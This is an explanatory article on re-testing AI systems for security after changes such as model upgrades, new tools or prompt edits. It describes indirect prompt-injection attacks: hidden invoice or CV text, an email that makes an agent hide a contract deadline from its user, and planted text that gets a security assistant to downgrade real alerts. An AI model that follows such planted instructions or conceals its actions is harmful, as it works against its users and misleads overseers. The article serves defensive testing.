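# Penetration testing after significant change to an AI system

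## What a penetration test of an AI system shows

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break a system's security by acting as an attacker would, within agreed limits. Organisations commission these tests for their networks and websites, and now also for AI systems such as chatbots, coding assistants and *agents*, in which a model chooses and carries out actions through other software. The testers report what they managed to do, with evidence. Their report describes one configuration of the system on the days they tested it.

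Owners rarely leave an AI system in that configuration for long. They switch to a newer model, reword the instructions, add a tool or connect another data store. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) warns that such updates can make a test result out of date. A *significant change* is one likely to affect security enough that nobody should rely on the earlier result without checking it. Judging whether a change is significant requires some knowledge of what the system consists of and what a test of it can find.

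### The parts of an AI application

As an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support assistant built on a language model, which receives text and produces text. The shop rents the model from an AI company. The application places a *system prompt* before anything the customer types. This prompt contains the shop's standing instructions, such as the tone to take and a rule to show customers only their own orders. Filters check the text on its way in and out, for instance to stop card numbers. A *retrieval index* holds the shop's help articles in searchable form, and the application fetches the passages closest to each question and adds them to the model's input. Some assistants also have memory, meaning notes from past conversations that the application feeds into later ones, but this one starts each conversation afresh.

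A *tool* is a function the model can call to act outside itself. The model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text. The support assistant has two tools, one to open a ticket for the shop's staff and one to look up an order. Developers can also add a *connector*, a packaged link to an outside service that provides data, tools or both.

Permissions are very important and easy to overlook. A tool can run with the permissions of the signed-in customer or those of the application itself. The shop chose the second option, which was easier, so its look-up tool uses an account that can read every order. Only the rule in the system prompt stops a customer from getting a stranger's address.

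*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, lists two further parts that customers never see. One is a channel through which a person can approve or stop an action. The other is the log of what the system did, which testers need to prove that an attack caused a particular tool call.

An *untrusted source* is any input the model reads that an outsider can write to. The support assistant has two, the customer chat and the files customers upload. The help articles don't count because only staff can edit them. A *consequential action* is one that can leak data, spend money, change records or otherwise cause harm. Both of the assistant's tools can take such actions, since an order look-up can leak an address and a ticket changes the shop's records. An *attack path* runs from an untrusted source, through the model, to a consequential action. The *attack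 surface* is all such paths plus conventional entry points like servers and passwords.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker talks to the model, for example when a customer uses the chat to get the assistant to look up someone else's order. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in content that the model reads for another person. A seller might send a customer an invoice containing instructions in white text on a white background. When the customer uploads the invoice to ask a question about it, the model also reads the hidden text. Prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, which is input that makes a model produce output that its safety training is meant to prevent. Looking up an order is an ordinary request, so safety training gives the model no reason to refuse it.

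SQL injection is a similar problem in web applications. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the customer's data so that the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The application joins the system prompt, the conversation, the help passages and the uploaded invoice into one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, from which the model predicts the next token. Nothing in this process marks some of the text as the shop's instructions and the rest as material to read. His own example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate adds hidden text telling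 the model to approve the application.

He therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks they can only make attacks on a language model rarer and less damaging. In his view, a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of the technology.

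Allahbakhsh and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They cite research that trains models to rank the developer's instructions above other text, or that formats the two differently, and conclude that separation is fragile and hard to validate over a multi-step task, but not impossible. David C also accepts that such methods make injection harder, so the two positions are closer than they look. On either view, a tester can't tell from a design document whether a given model will resist a given injection. The tester has to try it, and the result holds for the model and set-up tested.

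*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that produced the largest set of trials among these works. Over about three weeks, 464 participants made roughly 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each attacker controlled part of one outside source, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. In one case, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox carries the injection. The model marks a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves the deadline out of the summary.

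Attackers succeeded against every model, in 8,648 attempts or about 3% of the total. The attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Real attackers usually lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They tested models of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation, and the rates do not carry over to later models. Even a 0.5% rate means one success in 200 attempts on average, and an attacker can easily send 200 emails.

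The harm a successful injection can do depends on which tools the model can use. Qi and colleagues compare a plain chatbot, where an injection may produce misleading text, with an agent, where the same injection may run code or send data out. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025 and Microsoft has since patched. It allowed a specially written email to expose sensitive data without the recipient clicking on anything. As a rule of thumb, David C suggests assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. For the support assistant, that means an outsider could read any order in the shop and file tickets in its name. He also passes on a remedy from a public exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is to cut the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.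 A shop that followed it would switch off the order look-up whenever the model was processing a stranger's invoice.

### The test and its near relatives

The standard account of penetration testing is *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide defines penetration testing as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features. It divides the work into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the parties set goals and rules and get management's approval, but do no testing. In discovery, the testers gather information about the target and compare what they find with known weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those weaknesses, then return to discovery and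 use whatever they gained to learn more about the target.

Approval matters because testers do things that an organisation's own policies normally forbid. A document called the *rules of engagement* gives them permission, and for an AI system it has to cover more than a list of servers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want it to state whether testers may inject prompts, alter documents that the system retrieves, create fake tickets or trigger real tool calls. If the shop's rules cover only the website and its login page, testers aren't allowed to upload an invoice containing malicious instructions, so they will miss the most likely attack. The login page still belongs in the test because an AI application runs on accounts, cloud services and databases that attackers can break into in the usual ways.

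A *vulnerability scan* is cheaper and faster than a penetration test. An automated scanner compares software versions and responses with a database of known flaws. According to Scarfone and colleagues, scanners find surface vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that exist in isolation, and raise many false alarms. They miss cases where several minor weaknesses add up to a serious one, which is what most penetration testers look for. On the shop's servers, a scan might find an outdated library. It would find nothing wrong with the invoice, because no component that handles it has a flaw anyone could list in a database. The upload works, the model reads the file, and the look-up tool returns the requested order.

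A *benchmark evaluation* runs a model through a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers automatically. In January 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance for such evaluations. It recommended them especially where time, expertise or money is short, and acknowledged that they cannot meet every objective. Security is hard to benchmark because, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, a fixed benchmark keeps using attacks devised for older models, while *adaptive attacks*, which attackers revise in response to the defence they meet, have got past defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. A good score for the shop's model would also not cover the shop's system prompt, its tools or the account behind the order look-up, which has full read access.

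*Red teaming* is harder to distinguish from penetration testing. In AI, the term usually covers any organised effort to make a system misbehave, from jailbreaks to prompt injection. Official documents clearly separate it from benchmarking. NIST's plan for its ARIA evaluation programme has separate levels of testing for confirming what a model can do, stress-testing applications with red teams, and studying people in regular use. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, excludes red teaming from its scope and describes it as adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities. That description also fits penetration testing. But a red team can stop once it gets a harmful reply, while a penetration tester has to show that a particular kind of attacker, with access they could realistically have, can cause a particular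 harm, and has to recommend a remedy.

### Penetration with no break-in

Conventional testers show that an attack worked by gaining something, such as administrator rights, a copy of the database or control of a server. The forged invoice may give them none of these. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a broader definition of success: an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they can realistically get its AI to behave in a way that defeats an operational objective, given a threat model the testers have specified. An *operational objective* is an outcome or limit that the system should preserve even under attack. A *threat model* describes who the attacker is and what they can reach.

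Their example is an assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, rates their severity and recommends which ones a human analyst should see. The attacker has no password and no access to the system prompt, but can put text where the assistant will later read it, such as a web page or a log entry. The attacker uses this text to instruct automated systems to treat the related alerts as false positives. If the assistant follows the instruction, it downgrades a serious alert and the intrusion continues, even though every server is intact. Destructive actions in this system need human approval, but that doesn't help because the assistant has shaped what the analyst sees.

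To test for this, they would first run the alert without the planted text and confirm that the assistant escalates it. Then they would add the text and run the same alert many times, because a model can respond differently to the same input. They would record the model version, system prompt, tool permissions and outcome of each run. The finding would be a success rate under those conditions. They report no results from such runs, so the example explains the definition but doesn't show how often this kind of attack works.

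The definition adds little for a leaked address, because disclosure of private data has always counted as a security failure, whoever or whatever disclosed it. It adds more for the support assistant's ticket tool. Suppose hidden text in an upload makes the assistant open a ticket stating that a manager has approved a refund, and a member of staff pays the refund. Nobody gained access to anything, and the ticket tool worked as designed, so a tester with a conventional checklist might record this as an odd model error. Under the wider definition it is a penetration, provided the shop had an objective that tickets must not misstate approvals.

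The definition also rules things out, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues spell this out in five possible results:

- confirmed penetration;
- conditional penetration, which happens only under certain configurations or permissions;
- behavioural susceptibility, where an attacker can steer the system but breaks no objective;
- ordinary model failure with no attacker behind it;
- no penetration observed, which holds only for the scenarios and assumptions of the test.

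When a system is about to change, susceptibility deserves more attention than its middle ranking suggests. An upload that makes the assistant promise to email a stranger does no harm while the assistant can't send email. If the assistant is given an email tool, the same upload may become a confirmed penetration.

The weak point is that the owner writes the objectives. If the owner adds "the assistant must never insult anyone", a jailbreak that produces an insult counts as a penetration, and the security tester is now doing safety evaluation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues accept this because they want red teaming and penetration testing to converge. They concede that objectives depend on context and partly on values, and that there is no settled way to score severity. Two competent teams with different objectives could therefore test the same assistant and reach different verdicts. Writing the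 objectives down before the test leaves less freedom in deciding what counts as a penetration. An owner who wants a firmer boundary can also restrict the penetration test to attack paths that end in a consequential action and leave offensive replies to a separate safety evaluation. That boundary suits a system with tools better than an assistant that only advises people, where the harm comes from somebody taking the advice.

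### Two meanings of "re-test"

The shop now plans to move its assistant to a newer model, give it two more tools (one sends email, the other issues refunds), and connect it to a shared mailbox that accepts email from anyone.

| | Today | After the planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Current version | Newer version |
| Untrusted sources | Customer chat, uploaded files | Customer chat, uploaded files, shared mailbox |
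| Consequential actions | Open a ticket, look up an order | Open a ticket, look up an order, send email, issue a refund |

Suppose too that the last penetration test found the forged-approval trick, and the shop has since fixed it by labelling any ticket text that comes from an upload. The owner asks a security firm for a "re-test", which could mean either of two jobs.

A *fix retest* checks that attackers can no longer exploit a known weakness after a repair. The tester starts from the old finding, repeats the attack on the ticket tool, tries variations and reports whether any still work. A *post-change test* looks for exposure that a change has created. Exposure is an attack path that an attacker can use in practice to cause harm. The tester has no old finding to work from, so they start from the right-hand column of the table and try to discover what an outsider could now do with a mailbox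 and a refund tool.

The guidance does little to distinguish the two jobs. Scarfone and colleagues describe administrators who fix a problem during a test and expect the assessors to confirm the repair immediately, which is a fix retest. Their scheduling advice combines the two jobs by suggesting that an organisation might wait to test until it has corrected known weaknesses or carried out a planned upgrade. Allahbakhsh and colleagues discuss the validation of repairs and the staleness of old results separately, but name neither job.

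Confusing the two can leave part of the system untested. A firm that takes "re-test" to mean the narrow job will repeat the forged-approval attack, find that it fails and send a clean report without having tested the mailbox with any hostile emails. Conversely, testers busy with refunds may never go back to the ticket tool. The newer model could also undo the repair, because the label on the ticket text helps only if the model copies uploaded text into the labelled field, and the new version may rephrase it somewhere else. Many teams keep a *regression suite*, a stored set of earlier attacks that they rerun on each new version, partly to catch this.

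A repair is also a change. If the shop had rewritten the system prompt to stop forged approvals, the new wording would affect how the model handles every other conversation, but a fix retest would cover only the conversations about approvals. The owner needs a post-change test for the three planned changes and a fix retest for the ticket repair. The fix retest needs to be done on the new model, which customers will be using.

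## Which changes count as significant

The online shop plans to replace its model, add two tools and connect a mailbox, which few people would call minor changes. Most changes are harder to judge. If someone rewords a line of the system prompt, or the AI company updates the model it rents out, the shop's owner has to decide whether the last penetration test still applies. Regulators and standards bodies define significant change, or something close to it, in several ways. Their definitions differ in the threshold they set and in what they require once a change crosses it, which may be a new approval, a new test or only a notice to customers.

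### Changes that reopen an approval

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (December 2018). Before an agency can run a system, a senior official has to accept its risks, and a significant change may require that official to decide again. NIST defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Posture means the state of the system's defences, including how well the organisation can react to an attack.

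NIST's examples of significant changes include an upgraded operating system or application, a change in how the system processes information or in the types of information it handles, and a modification to its security controls. Other examples come from outside the system, such as a new business function or credible information that someone is targeting the organisation. Any of these changes is significant only if it is likely to affect the system's security or privacy. Each organisation sets its own criteria and can use an impact analysis to apply them. If the official has to decide again whether to authorise the system, assessors look only at the controls that the change affects and reuse earlier results where they can.

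None of these examples mentions a model or a prompt, although they are general enough to cover both. NIST is also planning *control overlays* (sets of security controls adapted to a particular use) for AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents. For now, the word "likely" is hard to apply, because nobody knows how well a newer model resists injection until somebody attacks it. An owner who waits for evidence that harm is likely may therefore let through the change they understand least.

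The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) defines a *substantial modification* as a change to a system already on the market or in use that meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Second, the change affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

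Cybersecurity is among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so a change that left a system open to attack could qualify as a substantial modification. But the definition excludes changes that the provider planned for in the initial assessment. If that assessment covered a model upgrade, for example, carrying out the upgrade is not a substantial modification, even though the last penetration test was done on the old model.

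The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, so it would cover the CV-scoring system in David C's example. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The shop's support assistant probably falls under neither.

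### Changes that call for a new test

Among these documents, only the payment-card standard explicitly makes a penetration test the consequence of a significant change. Card brands and banks can require businesses that handle card payments to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS. Its current text is version 4.0.1. The standard protects the *cardholder data environment*, which is roughly the systems that handle card data and whatever could affect their security. It lists six kinds of change that a business has to evaluate:

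- new hardware, software or network equipment in the environment;
- replacements and major upgrades of what is already there;
- changes in how account data flows or where the business stores it;
- changes to the boundary of the environment or the scope of the assessment;
- changes to supporting infrastructure, such as logging and directory services;
- a change of outside supplier, or in what a supplier provides.

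The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is meant by "significant change" in PCI DSS?*, a published answer to a common question, explains that each item on the list could affect security and that the business must evaluate whether it is significant in its own environment. The result depends on the configuration, so a listed change is not automatically significant, though people sometimes read the list that way.

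A business must run internal and external penetration tests at least once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. Its own staff may do the testing if they are qualified and organisationally independent. After a significant change, the business must also confirm that every applicable requirement is in place on the new or changed systems, according to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.2*, a third-party copy of part of the standard.

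The PCI Security Standards Council requires businesses that rely on segmentation controls to run penetration tests on them after *any* change, not just a significant one. These controls are barriers, such as firewalls, that isolate the cardholder data environment from the rest of the network. Every change requires a test because the security of the whole environment depends on the isolation working. By the same reasoning, the shop should test any edit, however small, to the system-prompt rule that keeps customers out of each other's orders.

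PCI DSS would cover the shop's assistant only if the assistant could handle card data or affect the systems that do. The new refund tool could bring the assistant into scope by connecting it to the payment system. In that case, the shop would have to evaluate the addition under the fourth bullet above, as a change to the boundary.

The standard written specifically for AI is less strict about testing. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard, numbered EN 304 223, from a body best known for telecommunications standards. ETSI published this version in December 2025. Its exact verbs matter, because in a standard "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation:

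- Developers *should* treat major updates to an AI system "as though a new version of a model has been developed", and so carry out new security testing and evaluation (provision 5.4.1-2).
- Developers and system operators *shall* re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3).
- Developers and system operators *shall* carry out threat modelling and risk management for security risks that arise from a new or updated setting or configuration option (5.1.3-1.1).

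A system operator is whoever deploys or maintains the system, and a developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or system. The shop is both, because it built its assistant on a rented model. It must therefore re-run evaluations before it moves to the newer model and update its threat model when it changes a setting. New security testing after a major update is only a recommendation.

ETSI's list of defined terms does not include "major" or "evaluation". A shop could argue that running an automated benchmark on the newer model satisfies provision 5.2.3-3, even though the rest of the assistant would go untested. Another provision narrows this gap a little by stating that system operators "shall" test a system before deploying it, but whether upgrading a system already in use counts as deploying it again is open to interpretation.

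### Changes that customers must hear about

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, has the most detailed rules on change of any of these bodies, and its examples mention AI directly. However, the rules cover notifying customers about changes and don't specify when to run a penetration test.

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a cloud provider classifies a change by answering questions in a fixed order. The provider first decides whether the change is significant at all. If it is, the provider checks whether it would move the service into a different certification class, which requires a new assessment. The provider then checks whether the change is *routine recurring*, such as ordinary patching, and next whether it is *transformative*, meaning that it alters the service's risk profile or needs extensive new security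 work. Any other significant change is *adaptive*, the category FedRAMP expects to cover most changes that don't happen regularly.

For an adaptive change, the provider has to notify its government customers within 10 business days after finishing. A transformative change needs much more warning:

- initial plans at least 30 business days before starting;
- final plans at least 10 business days before starting;
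- a notice within 5 business days after finishing;
- another within 5 business days after completing the security checks, with any new risks they brought to light.

Routine recurring changes need no notice. In an emergency, a provider can make even a transformative change before sending the paperwork. Providers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026, and those that already hold a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, subject to a grace period.

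In FedRAMP's two AI examples, the type of change depends on what happens to customer data. Adding models to an already approved AI service is adaptive, as long as this doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects that data in a different way, for instance by bringing in a new outside service or training on the data, is transformative. If a federal agency used the shop's assistant, adding the newer model would probably be adaptive. The shared mailbox would probably be transformative if it ran on another company's service.

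This sorting works well for privacy, because a customer wants to know early that its data will go somewhere new. It works less well for prompt injection, because a newer model may run on the same servers and see the same data, yet follow hidden instructions more often. FedRAMP describes adaptive changes as ones that bring no significant new security risks, so a provider that knew the new model was weaker could not honestly use the category. But the provider would know this only if it had already attacked the model, which the notification rules don't require. The rules recommend that an outside assessor review a change before it starts only if the change is transformative and involves security decisions that need human judgement.

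The older process, described in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* (now kept online only for reference), involved more checking. A government official had to approve adaptive and transformative changes in advance, and then an assessor tested the result. Providers could reuse some findings from that work in their next annual assessment, but not penetration test results.

### Hard cases

A simple version upgrade with a release note is easy to classify under any of these definitions. The following six are not.

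*The provider updates a hosted model without telling anyone.* The shop's code and the name of the model it calls stay the same. PCI DSS would require the shop to evaluate the update, because what a supplier provides has changed. The update also fits NIST's definition, since an upgraded component may affect security. But the shop can't apply either rule to an update it doesn't know about. ETSI recommends that developers offer preview access and *versioned APIs*, which let a customer request an exact version of the model. If the shop can do this, it can choose when to move to a new version, at least until the provider retires the old one. If it can't, it has to watch for changes in behaviour, for example by running a few stored attacks every night.

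The risk of a one-line edit to a system prompt depends on the line. A request for a friendlier tone seems harmless, but a change to the privacy rule about orders could expose other people's addresses. A release team could file either edit under FedRAMP's routine category, which includes normal improvements in a regular development cycle. NIST's list distinguishes them better, because rewording the privacy rule modifies a security control. Changes in tone can matter too, however. An instruction to refuse fewer requests, written to please customers, may also make the model more willing to obey an attacker. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts. Without one, nobody could later tell which line changed.

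*A connector gains permissions.* Suppose the mailbox connector begins with access to one shared mailbox. Months later, its supplier releases an update that can read every staff mailbox, and an administrator accepts it. The list of connectors stays the same. The only technical change may be a new access token, and FedRAMP gives generating or refreshing tokens as an example of a routine change. That makes sense when a token replaces an identical one, but this token allows more access than the old one, so an email from a stranger could now lead the model to private staff correspondence. The ETSI provision that best fits this case requires developers and system operators to grant only the permissions that the system needs on other systems and to assess the risk of granting them.

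*The shop switches on memory.* The developer may only have to change one setting. Until now, a malicious invoice could affect only the conversation in which a customer uploaded it. With memory, the model may save a note based on the invoice's hidden text and read it in a conversation a week later, when there is no invoice to inspect. ETSI's requirement on new settings clearly applies. Under NIST's definition, the shop would point to the change in what the system stores. PCI DSS would become relevant only if account data could end up in the notes.

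*The shop removes a filter.* Suppose the shop turns off the filter that blocks card numbers because it keeps blocking order numbers by mistake. The assistant has the same inputs and tools as before, so an owner who looks only for additions will see no reason to test. NIST's example of a modified control covers the removal. The PCI DSS list may cover it too, because card numbers that the filter used to stop may now flow into the model and then into the logs.

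*Many small changes add up.* Over six months the shop makes 30 prompt edits, rewrites its help articles and accepts two minor model updates. The release team compares each change with the version before it and judges none of them significant. The assistant may now have little in common with the one the testers attacked. FedRAMP's categories don't catch this, because a provider applies them to one change at a time. The 12-month limit in PCI DSS restricts how long changes can build up between tests, and ETSI recommends monitoring for gradual as well as sudden changes in behaviour that could affect security. It takes less work to compare each release with the last *tested* configuration instead of the last release, which keeps the accumulated differences visible until the next test.

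### Whether a broad definition stops releases

A definition broad enough to cover all six cases will also cover a great deal of ordinary work. The same problem came up in 2009, when a NIST draft defined a significant change as one with "the potential to affect" a system's security. In OWASP's *NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a wiki page of comments on the draft from a software-security community, Dan Philpott argued that the wording covered almost anything anyone does on a computer. He suggested "likely to affect" as one alternative, and NIST's current wording is close to it.

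Walter Houser, another commenter, was more worried about incentives. He wrote that many people already never treated any change as significant, largely to avoid a new authorisation. Agencies might also put off valuable upgrades for the same reason. He wanted a new authorisation only after a fundamental transformation of a system's architecture, mission or technology, with monitoring for all other changes.

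FedRAMP made a related argument when it replaced advance approval with notification. According to its *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), the need to ask permission had been one of the biggest reasons for companies to build separate government versions of their services. FedRAMP wanted agencies to get new capabilities without undue delay, though it still expects strict change management. Neither Houser nor FedRAMP says how many upgrades the approval rules held back, so the size of the effect is unclear. But such rules plausibly do delay upgrades, and the delay itself harms security when the upgrade contains fixes.

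The objection is stronger for AI systems, because their owners may edit prompts every week. If each edit required hiring a security firm for two weeks, the shop would stop improving its assistant or, more likely, start classifying every edit as minor to avoid the testing.

Significant changes don't all need the same large test, contrary to the objection. Deciding whether to recheck an old result is separate from deciding how much to test. A prompt edit may need only an automated rerun of the regression suite, while a refund tool needs people who try to steal money with it. The standards allow for this variation. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts that the type, depth and complexity of a penetration test will depend on the environment, and NIST limits reassessment to the affected controls. Graded testing makes a broad definition practical, because wrongly treating a small change as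 significant wastes only an hour of computer time.

A business that has judged a change significant under PCI DSS can make its penetration test smaller, but it still has to do one. The PCI Security Standards Council describes penetration testing as a highly manual process and doesn't accept a vulnerability scan as a substitute. An automated rerun of old attacks would presumably be unacceptable for the same reason.

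Grading also leaves Houser's problem in place, because a team under pressure to release can label a change "regression suite only" instead of calling it insignificant. FedRAMP addresses this by requiring providers to keep auditable records of how they classified each change. The shop could do something similar by writing down its criteria in advance and having somebody outside the release team apply them. These steps don't guarantee honest classification, but they make it easier to spot when a team has chosen a label for convenience.

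### A working test of significance

The official definitions leave the owner to decide what "likely to affect security" means for a system built around a language model. The concepts used so far can make that more precise. With the last tested configuration in one hand and the proposed one in the other, the owner asks three questions:

1. **Attack paths.** Does the change add or widen an untrusted source, a consequential action, or a connection between the two?
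2. **Success rates.** Could attacks on the existing paths succeed more often?
3. **Consequences.** Could a successful attack do more harm than before?

If any answer is yes, the change is significant. If the owner doesn't know, the answer counts as yes until somebody has checked. This rule is stricter than NIST's "likely" and is practical only because the check can be small.

The owner can usually tell whether a change opens new attack paths from a diagram and a list of permissions. Finding out whether attacks succeed more often requires an experiment, and the simplest is to run the same attacks the same number of times on the old and new versions. The owner should decide beforehand how large a rise would matter. Even if the rerun shows no significant rise, the new version may be more vulnerable to other attacks, since the stored ones may be attacks it happens to resist.

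The question about consequences is easy to forget because it can apply when the other two answers are no. Suppose outsiders send the shop 1,000 malicious emails a month, that 0.5% of them succeed, and that the refund tool can pay out at most £50 at a time. A rough estimate of the monthly loss multiplies the three numbers:

1,000 × 0.005 × £50 = £250

If a manager raises the refund limit to £500, the estimate rises to £2,500, even though there is no new attack path and the success rate is unchanged. If the limit stays at £50 but a newer model raises the success rate to 2%, the estimate is £1,000. These figures are invented and are based on a fixed number of attempts, which is optimistic. An attacker who finds an email that works will send more of them, so the loss could grow much faster than the success rate.

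Applied to the hard cases and the new refund limit, the questions give these answers:

| Change | Attack paths | Success rate | Consequences | Least testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent model update | Same | Unknown | Same | Regression suite, then new attacks on the most harmful paths |
| Prompt edit, tone only | Same | Unknown, probably similar | Same | Regression suite |
| Prompt edit, privacy rule | Same | May rise | Same | New attacks on the order look-up |
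| Connector gains permissions | Wider | Unknown | Greater | Post-change test of every path through the connector |
| Memory switched on | New source (saved notes) | Unknown | Greater, as harm can carry over | Post-change test across several conversations |
| Filter removed | Same | May rise | Same | Attacks that the filter used to block, and new ones |
| Many small changes | Compare with last tested version | Unknown | Compare with last tested version | Whatever the combined difference calls for |
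| Higher refund limit | Same | Same | Greater | New attacks on the refund tool |

Some of these entries are debatable. An owner might reasonably skip new attacks after a silent update if the model can only read public help articles, because even frequent successful attacks would do little harm. Another owner might want a human tester to attack the assistant after every prompt edit if it moves large sums. The table applies only to the shop, and the questions should have different answers for a different system.

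The working test doesn't replace any legal or contractual trigger. A business under PCI DSS still has to evaluate the six kinds of change, and a FedRAMP provider still has to send its notices. The working test also misses improvements in attackers' methods, because it only compares two versions of the system. NIST allows for this by treating credible news of a threat as a possible significant change in the system's environment. The 12-month limit in PCI DSS applies even if the business has changed nothing. The shop needs its own deadline for testing the assistant again, regardless of how it answers the working test's questions.

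## How a change alters the attack surface

To judge whether a change adds or widens an attack path, the shop's owner needs a list of the paths before and after the change. Comparing two versions of a system this way is an old idea in software security, but it needs some adapting to fit a system built around a language model.

### Attack surfaces in ordinary software

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed comparing versions of a system by counting the opportunities each offers an attacker, instead of counting bugs. According to Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, the three researchers tried this on seven versions of Windows. They picked 20 features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, weighted each one and added up the weights. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest attack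 surface, which was consistent with the versions' relative susceptibility to the worms of the time.

The weights came from the researchers' own knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights, so they worked out a definition that non-experts could apply. The definition starts from the observation that many attacks require sending data into a system or getting data out of it. An *entry point* is a piece of the program's code that receives data from outside, and an *exit point* is a piece that sends data out. *Channels*, such as network connections, carry the data. *Data items*, such as files, let an attacker reach the program indirectly, by writing something the program reads later. The attack surface is the set of entry and exit points, channels and data items that an attacker can use.

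Manadhata and Wing weight each part of the attack surface by the damage it could do relative to the effort an attacker needs, so code that runs with administrator rights counts for more. They use the result only to compare similar systems, such as two versions of one program. If a program's attack surface is larger, an attacker could probably exploit its existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but the program doesn't necessarily have more vulnerabilities.

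They also point out that assumptions change, so something that was not an error can become one later. Suppose the developers of the shop's order look-up tool assumed that whoever was asking had signed in as a customer. That assumption fails when the assistant starts to read a mailbox that accepts email from anyone, even though nobody has changed the tool.

### Counting paths through a model

In an ordinary program, the code determines which entry points lead to which exit points. Text typed into a login form goes to the password check and, unless there is a bug, no further. A language model has no such fixed routes, since any text it reads can lead it to call any of its tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, therefore draws attacks as a graph from the attacker's content, through the model, to a harmful action. In one example, a coding assistant reads a project's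 description page, finds a hidden instruction and runs a malicious program. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

On that assumption, every untrusted source can lead to every consequential action that the model can take in the same conversation, so the number of attack paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of actions. The shop's assistant has two of each today, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 paths. With the mailbox and the two new tools, it will have 3 × 4 = 12 paths. The table shows which change creates each path.

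| | Open a ticket | Look up an order | Send email | Issue a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | Exists today | Exists today | New tool | New tool |
| Uploaded files | Exists today | Exists today | New tool | New tool |
| Shared mailbox | New source | New source | Both changes | Both changes |

Eight of the 12 paths are new. In general, if a system has *S* sources and *A* actions, and a release adds *s* sources and *a* actions, the number of new paths is:

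(*S* + *s*)(*A* + *a*) − *SA* = *sA* + *Sa* + *sa*

For the shop, this is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. The last term, *sa*, counts the paths that exist only when both changes are live, and these are easy to miss. Suppose one team adds the mailbox, another adds the tools, and each tests its own work on a copy of the current assistant. The mailbox team tests two paths and the tools team tests four. Neither checks whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund, which is probably the attack a thief would try first. If the teams release one after the other, the later team can cover the two missing paths by testing against the live system.

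Moving to the newer model can change the attack success rate on all 12 paths, even though it adds no row or column to the table, because the same model reads every source and chooses every action. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attack success rates differed 17-fold between models. The shop's last penetration test covered four paths on the old model, so once all the changes are live, none of the 12 paths will have been tested with the model customers use.

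The number of paths depends on how finely the owner divides sources and tools. The mailbox could be one source, or three if the owner lists message text, attachments and sender names separately. A total of 12 therefore means little on its own, and comparing two versions works only if the labels stay the same. A path exists only where the model can both read the source and call the tool. If the shop ran a separate assistant for the mailbox and gave it no refund tool, the table cell for the mailbox and the refund tool would be empty.

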